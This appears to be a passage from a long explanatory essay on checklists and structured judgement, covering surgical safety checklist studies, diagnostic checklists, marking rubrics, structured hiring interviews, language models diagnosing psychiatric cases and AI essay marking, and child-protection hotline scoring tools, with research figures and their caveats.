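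| Before the first cut | Everyone gives their name and role; surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses then report in turn | Patient, operation and site; antibiotics in the last hour; risky steps, length and expected blood loss; sterile instruments; scans on display |
| Before the patient leaves the room | Nurse, then surgeon and anaesthetist | Operation performed; instruments, sponges and needles counted; specimens labelled; faulty equipment; concerns about recovery |

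Some items guard against forgetting. If nobody has given the antibiotic, the anaesthetist can give it then, and if a sponge is missing, the team can look for it. Other items guard against assumptions. A surgeon who expects heavy bleeding may assume that the anaesthetist expects it too, so the team discusses blood loss at each of the first two pauses. At the end, the nurse confirms which operation the surgeon performed, because the plan may have changed.

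The list may also help when junior staff defer to rank. A nurse who notices a problem might keep quiet if the surgeon seems confident, but the second pause gives her a turn to speak. The manual tells hospitals to let the coordinator hold up the operation until the team has dealt with each step. It warns that this may irritate colleagues, so hospitals should choose the coordinator carefully.

The manual recommends linking every item to a specific action and limiting each pause to a minute. It predicts that the list will be far less effective if teams use it only as a written form.

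### Eight hospitals before and after

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle and London to New Delhi and rural Tanzania. The researchers recorded outcomes for 3,733 patients before introducing the checklist and 3,955 patients afterward. The share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, and the share who died in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, or from roughly 56 deaths to 32. Neither fall is likely to be due to chance.

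The researchers also measured how often teams carried out six of the steps.

| Step | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patient and site confirmed aloud | 54.4% | 92.3% |
| Antibiotics given appropriately | 56.1% | 82.6% |
| Airway evaluated | 64.0% | 77.2% |
| Sponges counted | 84.6% | 94.6% |
| Oxygen monitor used | 93.6% | 96.8% |
| Enough drips in place when the team expected heavy bleeding | 58.1% | 63.2% |
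| All six | 34.2% | 56.7% |

The hospitals that improved most on these six steps did not have the biggest falls in complications. They should have if the list saved lives by getting those steps done. One hospital completed all six for 94.1% of patients before the list was introduced and 94.2% after, yet its complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. At another, completion rose from 3.6% to 55.3%, but complications fell only from 7.8% to 6.3%, which could easily be chance.

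The link is clearer for single steps. The largest fall in complications, from 21.4% to 5.5%, was at a hospital where the share of patients who got antibiotics properly rose from 29.8% to 96.2%. Wound infections there fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Complications across the other seven hospitals still fell from about 10% to 7%.

Haynes and colleagues suggest that introductions and briefings may have helped, though they couldn't measure how often these happened. They also consider the Hawthorne effect, in which people work better because they know someone is studying them. Results were similar whether or not a data collector was in the room, but without one, the surgical teams filled in the data sheets themselves, so they still knew about the study.

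A before-and-after study can't separate the effect of the checklist from the effects of everything else that changed at the same time. The researchers kept the study under a year to limit the effect of general improvements in surgery. But they also told each hospital where its care had fallen short and supported the launch with training and visits. The results therefore show what the whole programme achieved, of which the checklist was only one part.

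### A whole province adopts the list

In 2010, Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared three months of operations before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months afterwards. The comparison covered 101 hospitals and more than 200,000 operations.

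After adjustment for differences between patients, the share who died within 30 days or in hospital went from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the share with complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

This is good evidence against a large effect but not against a small one. The confidence interval for the odds of death runs from 20% lower to 3% higher, which rules out a drop as large as the one in the eight hospitals, where deaths fell by nearly half. But if the fall of 0.06 percentage points was real, it meant about 60 fewer deaths in three months, which would be well worth a few minutes of conversation per operation.

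### Were Ontario's patients too healthy to benefit?

One possible explanation is that Ontario's patients had less to gain. About 60% of them went home the same day, and a fifth had eye operations. Comparing patients at different levels of risk tests this explanation.

| Patients | Deaths before | Deaths after | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals, high-income countries | 0.9% | 0.6% | 33% |
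| Eight hospitals, lower-income countries | 2.1% | 1.0% | 52% |
| Ontario, all patients | 0.71% | 0.65% | 8% |
| Ontario, patients admitted to hospital | 1.71% | 1.58% | 8% |
| Ontario, emergencies | 4.51% | 4.12% | 9% |

Ontario's emergency patients were at higher risk than patients in either group of study hospitals, yet their death rate fell by only 9%, which could be chance. Low risk can explain why few lives were at stake in Ontario, but not why the relative fall in deaths was so small. Better care before the checklist was introduced might explain some of the difference, since the study hospitals in richer countries also had a smaller relative fall than those in poorer ones.

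### Weak designs and missing complications

Both studies compared patients before and after the checklist was introduced, without a control group, so neither design is strong. The Ontario study's advantage is that it covered nearly every hospital in the province. Urbach and colleagues point out that some of the thousands of hospitals using the checklist will improve by chance, and that these are more likely to publish their results. In Ontario, six hospitals had significantly fewer complications afterwards and three had significantly more. Chance alone would produce about five significant changes among 101 hospitals, but any of the six that improved could have published its results as evidence that the checklist worked.

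The Ontario study's weakness is that it counted complications from administrative records. These showed wound infections in about 0.6% of patients, compared with 6.2% in the eight hospitals before they adopted the checklist. Ontario's healthier patients probably account for part of the gap, but the records may also have missed many infections. Deaths are much harder to miss, so they are the better comparison.

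An article published by Longwoods objected to the Ontario study's method and conclusions, and warned that publishing the study might harm patients. The writers included people who had worked on the 2009 study and on introducing the checklist across Canada. They knew how hospitals had introduced it but also had a stake in its success.

### What the controlled trials add

When Urbach and colleagues published their results, no randomised trial had shown that the checklist worked. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, describes two trials that have since reported benefits.

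The larger trial covered 4,475 operations in two Norwegian hospitals and used a stepped-wedge design, in which five surgical specialties started using the checklist one after another in random order. Specialties that hadn't started yet served as a comparison for those that had, so a general improvement in surgery would show up in both. Complications fell significantly. The trial provided much less evidence about deaths, which are far rarer.

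The researchers weakened the comparison by leaving out 25.6% of the operations in the checklist phase because the teams hadn't followed the list. If teams tended to skip the list in risky operations, leaving those out would make the list look better than it was. But the patients who remained in the checklist group were more likely to be emergency cases, which would make the list look worse. We can't tell which bias was larger.

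The other trial randomly assigned 700 patients at an Indian hospital to surgery with or without the checklist. Deaths, bleeding and wound complications were less common with the checklist, but the total complication rate was not lower. The surgical teams knew which group each patient was in. They may have carried good habits over to patients without the checklist, which would hide some of its benefit, or taken extra care with checklist patients, which would exaggerate it.

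*The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (Qaiser, Noman and colleagues, 2024), a more recent review, includes national figures from Scotland. Deaths after surgery there fell by 36.6% in relative terms, with no similar trend among patients who didn't have surgery. This makes a general improvement in hospital care a less likely explanation, but other improvements in surgery could still explain the fall. The review also reports that acceptance of the checklist remains limited in developing countries, where the eight-hospital study found the largest fall in deaths.

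### Ticking the box without doing the step

Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. Leape, a public-health researcher at Harvard, argued in an editorial that such figures were unlikely to be true, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*.

His doubt seems reasonable. A coordinator, often a nurse in the operating theatre, typically decided whether the team had completed the checklist, and the province published the hospital's completion rate. An honest "no" made the hospital look bad, and the coordinator could avoid that simply by ticking the box. Participants in Holstein and colleagues' experiment gave in to a similar temptation when they claimed a bonus for solving a case and then copied the AI's answer.

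A surgical team can use the checklist without completing every step. In the eight-hospital study, only 56.7% of patients received all six measured steps even after the list was introduced. At the hospital with the largest fall in complications, recorded airway evaluations fell from 6.2% of patients to none, although the list includes a question about the airway for every patient. A team can answer "no difficulty" to that question without having examined the airway.

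Data from a Dutch hospital seem to be direct evidence that completing the list matters. Urbach and colleagues report that teams there fully completed the list in only 39% of operations after it became compulsory. Compared with the period before the list was introduced, the odds of death were 77% lower for patients whose teams completed it and 57% higher for patients whose teams didn't use it at all.

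Most of that contrast probably reflects which patients got a complete list. Suppose the list has no effect on deaths. A hospital performs 800 routine operations, in which 0.5% of patients die, and 200 emergency operations, in which 5% die. Staff complete the list for half the routine operations and a tenth of the emergencies. Of the 420 patients with complete lists, 3 die (0.7%), compared with 11 of the other 580 (1.9%). The list appears to save lives because staff in a hurry complete it less often for the sickest patients.

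Box-ticking remains a plausible explanation for Ontario's result, but nobody has measured how much of the difference it accounts for. To measure that, researchers would have to observe whether teams held the conversation, because a completed form doesn't show that they did.

### Does the list need training to work?

Ontario didn't require formal team training. Most of the studies that found effects as large as those in the eight hospitals either combined the checklist with extensive training or used much longer checklists covering the whole hospital stay. WHO also includes coaching, continuing feedback and active leadership among the conditions for success.

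Of the 101 Ontario hospitals, 97 introduced the checklist with an educational programme or other special measure. The eight study hospitals had a more demanding programme, with a local project leader, a full-time data collector and feedback on their weak points.

Rushed adoption doesn't explain the result well either. In its manual, WHO advises starting in one operating theatre, because the pilot hospitals that started in several theatres at once met the most resistance. In Ontario, 37 hospitals started using the checklist in the same month, shortly before public reporting began. Yet hospitals that had adopted it earlier did no better than those that adopted it late.

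Training could make the checklist work, or it could improve teamwork with or without a checklist. To find out, researchers could train staff at a group of hospitals and randomly choose half of those hospitals to use the checklist as well. On present evidence, a hospital that expects the checklist to help should budget for the training too.

### Checklists for diagnosis

A doctor can complete every step of an examination and still settle on the wrong disease. Diagnostic checklists are meant to prevent this by reminding her to consider alternatives or by listing diseases she might overlook.

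In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) tested both approaches on 90 medical students in Berlin. Each student diagnosed six simulated patients who were short of breath, and could order up to 30 tests. One group had no aid. Another had to write down and rank every diagnosis they considered. A third group did the same with a printed list of 17 possible diagnoses, which included the right one for half their patients. The researchers warned this group that the right diagnosis might not be on the list.

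| | Right diagnosis | Confidence (out of 100) | Minutes per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 49% | 59 | 2:59 |
| Prompt to write down and rank alternatives | 53% | 65 | 3:28 |
| Printed list, right diagnosis included | 75% | 73 | 3:52 |
| Printed list, right diagnosis missing | 43% | 68 | 4:20 |

Only the rise to 75% was statistically significant. The general prompt made little difference, perhaps because students told to think of alternatives still came up with only about four, as people in earlier studies had done without a prompt.

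The printed list seems to have worked by reminding students of diseases. Students who had it ordered about as many tests as the others, and the tests were no more relevant. But when the right diagnosis was on the list, they included it among their candidates 89% of the time, compared with 69% for students who had only the prompt. That 20-point difference is nearly as large as the 22-point difference in final accuracy.

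Kämmer and colleagues doubt the overall value of these lists because no list can include every disease, but their results suggest that a sensible list would help on average. The list raised accuracy by 26 points when it included the right diagnosis and lowered it by 6 when it didn't, so it would help on average if it included the right one for more than about 19% of patients (6/32). A sensible list of causes of breathlessness should easily do that. The gain might be smaller for experienced doctors, who already know what to consider.

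Confidence is a bigger worry, because a doctor who feels sure may stop looking for other diagnoses. Students with the printed list were significantly more confident than those without it, even when the list omitted the right diagnosis.

Other results are mixed. *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help* cites experiments in which clinicians, whatever their level of expertise, made fewer errors when they used a checklist to review their reading of a heart tracing or examination of a heart valve. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors* counts two Canadian heart studies in favour of checklists, but these appear to come from the same group of experiments, so they add little new evidence. It also describes a study in which a checklist of symptoms did no better than usual care. In *Diagnostic Errors*, lists of possible diagnoses made no significant difference to trainee oral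 and facial surgeons. The evidence is also thin. *Clinical checklists to reduce diagnostic error* found only 23 relevant studies, five of them randomised trials.

### Prompting an action or improving a judgement

A checklist is most likely to help when people already know the right action but have left it out. "Has the patient had antibiotics?" has a definite answer, and if the answer is no, someone can act at once. "Have you considered other diagnoses?" doesn't identify the diagnosis a doctor has missed, so she can honestly answer yes and still be wrong. The diagnostic checklists that helped included something more specific, such as the name of a disease.

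Results for the six steps in the eight-hospital study suggest the same distinction. Confirming the patient's identity improved by 38 points and giving antibiotics on time by 27. Having enough drips in place for heavy bleeding, which depends on someone predicting the blood loss, improved by only 5 points, which could be due to chance. This evidence is weak because few patients were expected to bleed heavily.

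The same reasoning should apply to people who review a computer's advice, although none of these trials tested it. The prompt "Compare the dose with the patient's weight" gives a pharmacist a specific check to do, while "Consider whether the software could be wrong" leaves her without one, like the students who received the general prompt.

Some items on the surgical checklist call for judgement, and for these WHO relies on a separate tool. The checklist prompts the anaesthetist to assess the airway, but a written grading scale helps her judge it. She should already have graded the airway by an accepted method when the coordinator asks whether it is difficult. One such method is the Mallampati score, which depends on how much of the throat is visible when the patient's mouth is open. If the score is 3 or 4, the team must have emergency equipment and a capable assistant ready before the anaesthetic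 begins.

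## Written scoring criteria in marking, hiring and diagnosis

An anaesthetist who uses the Mallampati score grades one feature of a patient's throat against a written scale. With a structured decision rubric, people grade several features this way and then combine the grades into a decision.

If a teacher decides before reading a set of history essays to mark argument, evidence, structure and style, she can't conclude after reading a favourite pupil's essay that flair matters more than evidence. Marking each criterion separately makes an impressive first paragraph less likely to raise the mark for evidence. If she leaves the overall mark until last, she is less likely to reach a verdict on the first page and read the rest for support. She could still adjust the marks afterwards to fit her verdict.

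### What averaging removes

Separate marks also help through simple arithmetic. Suppose an essay deserves 60 on each of four criteria, but the teacher's random errors make two marks too high, by 10 and 4, and two too low, by 6 and 12. In a second case, she makes the same errors and also takes 6 off every mark because the handwriting annoys her.

| | Argument | Evidence | Structure | Style | Average |
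|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deserved mark | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Random errors only | 70 | 54 | 64 | 48 | 59 |
| Random errors and dislike of handwriting | 64 | 48 | 58 | 42 | 53 |

The random errors nearly cancel out, but the dislike of the handwriting lowers the average by the full 6 points. If single marks have a random scatter of σ and a shared bias of b, the typical error of an average of n marks is √(b² + σ²/n). With a scatter of 10 and a bias of 6, the typical error is 11.7 for one mark and 7.8 for four, and it never falls below 6 however many criteria she adds.

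This assumes that the errors are independent. If the dazzling first paragraph raises all four marks, they share a bias, so it matters that she judges the criteria separately.

The criteria also have to be easy enough to judge. *Exploring noise in charity evaluations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that criteria reduce random error only if they are easier to assess than the final result. That condition is slightly too strict, because an average of four criteria is as reliable as one overall mark even if each criterion has twice the scatter. If the scatter is greater than that, splitting the judgement makes it less reliable, which might happen if one criterion were "originality" and nobody could define it.

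### The same story under two names

Racial prejudice is a shared bias, so averaging gives no reason to expect a rubric to remove it. A rubric might still help if clear criteria leave less room for prejudice in each mark. Quinn tested this in *Experimental Evidence on Teachers' Racial Bias in Student Evaluation* (2020) with 1,549 American teachers, who read a short handwritten story about a weekend, supposedly by a boy in second grade (aged seven or eight). Quinn randomly assigned each teacher one of two versions, which differed only in the name of the boy's brother. The name Dashawn suggested that the boy was Black, and Connor suggested that he was white.

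Teachers first rated the story without written criteria, on a seven-point scale from far below to far above grade level. About 35% put the "Connor" version at grade level or above, compared with 30% for the "Dashawn" version. They then used a four-level rubric for how well the writer recounted an event, from failing to recount one to giving a well-elaborated account. This time about 37% gave each version one of the top two ratings.

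The result is encouraging but less certain than it looks. Education Next's *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading*, Quinn's account for general readers, puts the first gap at 4.7 percentage points. If half the teachers saw each version, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty. By the same rough calculation, the rubric result is compatible with a gap of nearly 5 points in either direction. Quinn reports similar results from other analyses of the ratings.

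The two scales differed in more than clarity. Every teacher used the vague scale first, so the rubric ratings came from a second look at the story. The rubric also had fewer levels and covered only one quality, so a teacher who thought less of the "Dashawn" version's spelling or creativity had nowhere to record that. Bias may therefore have faded because the question was narrower, and it might have returned with a longer rubric that included a row for creativity. A designer could still use this result by choosing criteria that people can check against the text.

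Quinn also measured teachers' racial attitudes with a test of quick associations and questions about how warmly they felt towards each group. Neither measure predicted which teachers showed more bias, though only 675 teachers produced valid scores on the association test. On this evidence, a school couldn't use these measures to identify the teachers who need a rubric.

The teachers received no training in the rubric. Quinn notes that earlier research suggests rubrics don't make marking more reliable unless teachers learn how to use them. Teachers' standards can also shift while a rubric's wording stays the same. *Resetting the Score* (2020) examined scores from a standard rubric in a sequence of writing courses. Average scores rose during each course and dropped at the start of the next. Students may have forgotten over the winter break what they had learned, but teachers may also have marked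 more generously as a course went on, or given credit for things outside the rubric.

### Choosing the criteria before meeting the applicants

An employer can score applicants fairly on every criterion and still discriminate through the choice of weights. Suppose a man scores 9 for practical experience and 5 for education, while a woman scores 5 and 9. If experience counts for 70% of the total, he wins by 7.8 to 6.2. If education counts for 70%, she wins by the same margin. A recruiter who sets the weights after seeing both applicants can choose either and give a respectable reason.

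In *Constructed Criteria*, Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) asked participants to assess a man or a woman for a job such as police chief. Some applicants were streetwise, and others had more formal education. Participants decided that the job required whichever qualification the man had, although they didn't rate his qualifications higher than those of a woman with the same file. The discrimination disappeared when participants committed to the criteria before learning the applicant's sex.

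Those studies used hypothetical appointments and are more than twenty years old, so the size of the effect in a real selection panel today is uncertain. Even so, a panel should take the easy step of agreeing on the weights as well as the criteria before it opens the applications. If it agrees only on the criteria, members can still choose weights that favour a particular candidate.

### Do structured interviews predict performance?

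Hiring offers the most evidence on structured judgement in real organisations. In a structured interview, the employer asks every applicant the same job-related questions and scores the answers in a fixed way. In an unstructured one, the interviewer asks whatever seems interesting and forms an impression. Researchers compare the two by their validity, the correlation between interview scores and later job performance. A correlation of 0 means the scores don't predict performance at all, and 1 means they predict it perfectly.

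For more than two decades, psychologists relied on estimates of the validity of hiring methods that Schmidt and Hunter published in 1998. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues concluded that many of those estimates were too high in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022). They set out the consequences for employers in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023).

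| | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | A tenth of settings fall below | White–Black difference in scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.32 |

The last column is in standard deviations, so a smaller number means that white and Black people score more alike.

The revision concerns a correction for missing applicants. If a firm hires only people who score at least 8 out of 10, everyone whose work it can observe has a similar score, so the scores seem to predict little. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation between scores and job performance upwards. They took the size of the adjustment from studies that followed applicants into the job, where the problem can be severe. But about 80% of the studies had tested existing employees, whom the firm had hired by other means, so the problem was usually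 small. Applying the same large adjustment to those studies overstated how well the scores predicted performance.

Sackett and colleagues adjusted estimates only where they had a sound basis for doing so, which may understate validity in some cases. Their revision lowered the estimates for both structured and unstructured interviews but widened the gap between them from 0.13 to 0.23. This strengthens the case for structure, even though both kinds of interview predict job performance less well than psychologists had thought.

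Suppose an employer picks the half of applicants with the best interview scores, and that scores and performance both follow a bell curve. With a validity of 0.42, about 64% of those chosen would be in the better-performing half of all applicants. With a validity of 0.19, about 56% would be, and with a coin toss, 50%. Structure is a useful improvement over many appointments, but the interviewer would still often be wrong.

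The comparison doesn't isolate the scoring sheet, because structured interviews usually have better questions too, such as asking applicants about a time they dealt with an angry customer. Sackett and colleagues found that selection methods tailored to a particular job generally predicted performance best, so some of the benefit probably comes from studying the job before writing the questions. The employers who used structured interviews may also have been more careful in other ways. Results varied widely between settings, and in the worst tenth, structured interviews did no better than the average unstructured interview.

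### Delaying the overall verdict

A board deciding whether to buy another company faces some of the same problems as an interviewer. A charming chief executive or an early rumour of a bargain can bias how the board interprets everything it reads afterwards. In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony (2019) drew on the hiring research to propose a remedy called the mediating assessments protocol, named for the separate ratings that come between the evidence and the decision.

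Before anyone studies the target company, the board lists the judgements it will need, such as the state of the target's finances, the quality of its managers and the fit between the two product ranges. Different analysts then work on each question without conferring. Where they can, they compare the company with similar ones, writing "in the top fifth of comparable firms" instead of "strong". At the meeting, the board takes one assessment at a time. Each member writes down a rating, the board discusses the differences, and members rate again. The board discusses whether to buy only after the last assessment.

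Kahneman told *The Washington Post*, in an interview carried by the *NZ Herald*, that an essential purpose of the protocol is "to delay intuition". The board doesn't have to follow a formula when it decides. It may use its instincts, but only once it has the separate ratings in front of it.

In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman describes an interview system he introduced in the Israeli army in the 1950s. Interviewers scored recruits on six traits, one after another, then closed their eyes and gave an overall rating. The sum of the six scores predicted soldiers' performance much better than the army's old interviews had, and the intuitive overall rating did just as well as the sum. This suggests that intuition can be useful after people have considered the traits separately, though Kahneman compared the new system with the old one and didn't run a controlled trial.

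*The Mediating Assessments Protocol*, an extract from the book *Noise* by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), recommends the protocol for companies, hospitals, universities and government agencies, but no published trial seems to have tested the whole protocol. Sydney Business Insights' *Making better decisions every time* presents it as a way to make a better decision every time, which goes well beyond the evidence. Employers often pick the wrong person even with structured interviews, on which the protocol is modelled.

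Takeovers are a poor place to test the protocol, because a company makes few of them and may wait years to learn how each turned out. A bank that makes thousands of small-business loans could randomly assign some applications to the protocol. It would have to compare defaults across all the loans it made under each method, and it would never learn whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

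### Clear criteria and a wrong total

People can make each separate judgement correctly and still get the overall mark wrong, especially if someone has already suggested one. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a student's exercise and gave them a list showing which of its five answers were correct. The fair mark was 8 out of 10 when four answers were correct and 2 when only one was, but in both cases the exercise already had a mark of 5. The researchers told teachers, at random, that this mark came from either a colleague or an AI grader.

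A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points from the fair mark. The table shows how far teachers' final marks were from the fair mark on average.

| | 5 came from "a colleague" | 5 came from "an AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Fair mark 8, so 5 was too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Fair mark 2, so 5 was too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers left more of the harsh error in place when they thought an AI had made it. Goulas and colleagues report that, after adjusting for differences between teachers, the AI label increased the remaining error by 0.30 points, or 22%. The confidence interval is 0.10 to 0.50, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. The raw increase is 0.20 points, or about 14%. For the lenient error, the label made no significant difference, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of similar size.

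The errors that remained under both labels matter more than which label teachers saw. Teachers could have worked out the fair mark by counting the correct answers, yet their marks were off by at least 1.4 points on average, even when they thought a colleague had suggested the 5. The experiment had no group without a suggested mark, so we can't tell how much of the error the suggested 5 caused. Some teachers may have disagreed that a student with one correct answer deserved only 2. They also had little reason to mark carefully, since the only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity for each completed survey.

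The explanation for the AI effect is also weak. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to teachers crediting the harsh AI with greater ability. But they also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than the human colleague in both cases, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. They asked about ability after teachers had chosen a mark, so some teachers may have adjusted their opinion of the grader to fit the mark they chose.

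The teachers most swayed by the AI's harsh mark were younger, had higher degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The differences between groups are uncertain, but schools have no reason to assume from them that the teachers most confident with technology will be the best at checking the AI's marks.

In this experiment, the criteria had already been judged, but teachers chose the final mark freely. A rubric with a fixed rule for the total would have given 8 or 2, and a teacher who wanted another mark would have had to override it. Similarly, people in the visual-search experiments began to miss rare targets again once researchers added a final yes-or-no question.

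### Giving the criteria to a chatbot

Designers can also have the software follow written criteria, so that its advice contains fewer errors for a person to catch. *AI chatbots tend to overdiagnose mental health conditions* (Dolan, 2026) describes how researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, tried this with psychiatric diagnosis. They used 93 teaching cases from a book that accompanies the standard American manual of mental disorders, some to refine their questions and the rest to test the models.

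In one version, a language model read the case and predicted the most likely diagnoses. In the other, it answered yes-or-no questions that the researchers had adapted from a professional handbook, such as whether a symptom had lasted for a certain time. Each answer determined the next branch of a decision tree. This is close to a rubric, because the model assessed each criterion separately and a fixed rule turned the answers into a diagnosis.

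The tree raised the share of GPT-4o's diagnoses that were correct from about 40% to about 65%, but lowered the share of the case writers' intended diagnoses that it found from about 77% to about 71%. In a set of cases with 100 true diagnoses, these averages mean that the model would find 77 and add about 115 wrong ones without the tree, and would find 71 and add about 38 wrong ones with it. The tree would therefore prevent about 77 wrong diagnoses but miss 6 more correct ones. This would do more good than harm unless missing a disorder is more than about 13 times as harmful as a false diagnosis, as it might be if the disorder is life-threatening.

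The criteria needed careful wording even for a machine. The models at first confused "substance use" with the side effects of medicines and misread terms such as "ego-dystonic", which describes thoughts that feel alien to the person who has them. The researchers rewrote the questions until the models interpreted them as intended, much as an examiner might revise a rubric after markers misread it.

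A follow-up suggests that newer models may need less of this help. Sarma, Hanss and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models*, gave 106 cases from the same book to four models released in 2025. Without a decision tree, 53% to 76% of their diagnoses were correct, depending on the model, and they found 75% to 82% of the intended diagnoses. The best model did better than GPT-4o had with the tree, though the two sets of cases weren't identical. Sarma and colleagues didn't test the newer models with the tree.

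They tried a simpler check. The software took two of a model's diagnoses at a time and asked the model whether the patient needed both or whether one explained the case better. It then removed any diagnosis the model had rejected.

| Model | Wrong diagnoses before the check | Wrong diagnoses removed | Right diagnoses removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 133 | 54 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 108 | 36 | 5 |
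| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86 | 19 | 6 |
| o3-pro | 48 | 8 | 9 |

Across the four models, the check significantly raised the share of diagnoses that were correct. But for o3-pro, the most accurate model, it removed more correct diagnoses than wrong ones. Sarma and colleagues found no significant evidence that the benefit varied between models, though the study may have been too small to detect a difference. A designer who adds a check to a weak model should retest the check after upgrading the model, because a better model makes fewer errors for the check to catch and the check could remove more correct answers.

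The check also could never conclude that a patient had no disorder, because it stopped when only one diagnosis remained. One of the 106 patients had no disorder, and all four models diagnosed that patient with at least one. This hardly affects the results for a book of psychiatric cases, but it would matter a great deal for worried people who describe an ordinary bad month to a chatbot.

### When the criteria themselves are wrong

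A rubric can lead people to agree on the wrong answer. Sackett and colleagues estimate that years of experience, which would look like a sensible criterion in many job advertisements, has an average correlation of only 0.07 with job performance. White and Black people also differ on it by about half a standard deviation, so an employer who awards points for each year would put one group at a disadvantage while predicting almost nothing about performance. Agreeing on the criterion before seeing the applicants, as in Uhlmann and Cohen's studies, would only make the employer apply it consistently.

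A bad criterion in a company-wide rubric excludes the same people across the whole company. Interviewers without a rubric make different mistakes, so an applicant whom one rejects may impress another. But applicants and managers can challenge a written criterion, for example by asking why years of experience count, while nobody can inspect an interviewer's hunch.

Rubrics may also leave out things that are hard to score. Some of the Greek teachers said that a fair mark could depend on a student's illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances. One asked how to grade a girl who would be married off at 12 if she had to repeat the year. A mark meant to measure what a student knows probably shouldn't change for any of these reasons, but a decision about whether she moves up a year perhaps should. A school could separate the two by recording the rubric's mark unchanged and asking the teacher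 to give a written reason for any exception. Teachers might still make exceptions mainly for students they like, but the school could see the pattern.

Qualities that are easy to see can get more weight than more important ones. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* describes a study in which three leading AI systems, including versions of Claude and ChatGPT current in April 2026, marked more than 750 psychology essays. They gave the same degree class as the human markers only about half the time, often misjudged the best and worst work, and rewarded "style over substance". Human markers also disagree with one another, so not every mismatch was the software's error. But both software and tired examiners recognise polished prose more easily than an original argument.

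Comparing scores with later outcomes can reveal a bad criterion, but in hiring the comparison is limited because employers see the work only of people they hired, most of whom scored well. An employer checking whether people who scored well for teamwork became better colleagues has no such data on the applicants it rejected, and the same gap distorted the older estimates of validity. To find out whether a criterion is turning away good people, the employer would have to hire a few applicants whom the rubric would reject.

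## Child-protection hotlines: scoring forms and predictive scores

Unlike an employer that rejects applicants, a child-protection agency can learn a little about the families it decides not to visit, because another caller may report them or a child may be taken to hospital. Researchers can therefore check, at least roughly, whether a method of deciding which families to visit leaves children in danger.

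American child-protection agencies respond to about four million calls a year and can't visit every family. Suppose a neighbour rings a hotline to say that two children, aged four and seven, spend most evenings alone. The agency has to decide quickly whether to send an investigator.

### From the call to the decision

Structured Decision Making (SDM) is a set of forms that the Children's Research Center in Wisconsin developed for child-protection workers. In California, when a neighbour calls about a child, the worker compares the account with a list of written criteria and marks each one it meets, and one mark is enough for a visit. She then works through a decision tree of yes-or-no questions about neglect to determine whether the visit happens within 24 hours or ten days. If the neighbour can't answer a question, the worker rephrases it. If the answer is still unclear, she picks the answer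 that best protects the child.

She can also override the form, either under an exception the agency has written in advance or on her own judgment. If she thinks ten days is too long because the younger child is ill, she briefly describes the facts and asks a supervisor to approve a faster visit. She can also send an investigator even if she has marked no criteria.

This is close to a structured decision rubric, but a single mark is enough to send an investigator, so a worker's mistakes don't cancel out as they might in an average. Suppose the list has ten criteria and a hurried worker wrongly marks each one in 2% of harmless calls. If these errors are independent, she sends an investigator in response to 18% of harmless calls (1 − 0.98¹⁰). The criteria therefore need strict definitions.

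SDM also includes a risk form, which workers complete later. In North Carolina, they fill it in at the end of an investigation to classify families by their likelihood of future maltreatment, according to the state Department of Health and Human Services' *NC Risk Assessment Validation*. The form's designers chose the items from statistics on past cases, so it produces a predictive score even though a person enters the answers.

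Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. The tool works without answers from the worker. Its model uses hundreds of items of data to predict whether a child will later enter foster care (Allegheny County, 2019). The tool covers reports that state law allows the county to dismiss, such as those about neglect or truancy (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024).

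In the first version, one model estimated the chance that a child would enter foster care, and another estimated the chance of a further report. The software turned each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and showed the worker the highest. If the neighbour's two children scored 9 and 14 for foster care, and 12 and 16 for a further report, the worker would see 16. If either child scored 18 or more for foster care, the worker would need a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

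| | SDM hotline form | SDM risk form | Allegheny tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| When workers use it | During or just after the call | End of an investigation | When deciding whether to investigate |
| Evidence | The caller's account | The worker's answers about the family | Public records |
| Who judges the evidence | The worker | The worker, item by item | Nobody |
| Result | Visit or no visit, and how soon | Level of risk | Score from 1 to 20 |

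### Agreement, prediction and safety

A scoring form might make workers agree more often, predict harm better or keep children safer, but success at one doesn't guarantee the others. If an agency visited only families with even house numbers, its workers would always agree on whom to visit, but their choices wouldn't predict harm. Even a perfect prediction protects a child only if someone acts on it and the visit helps.

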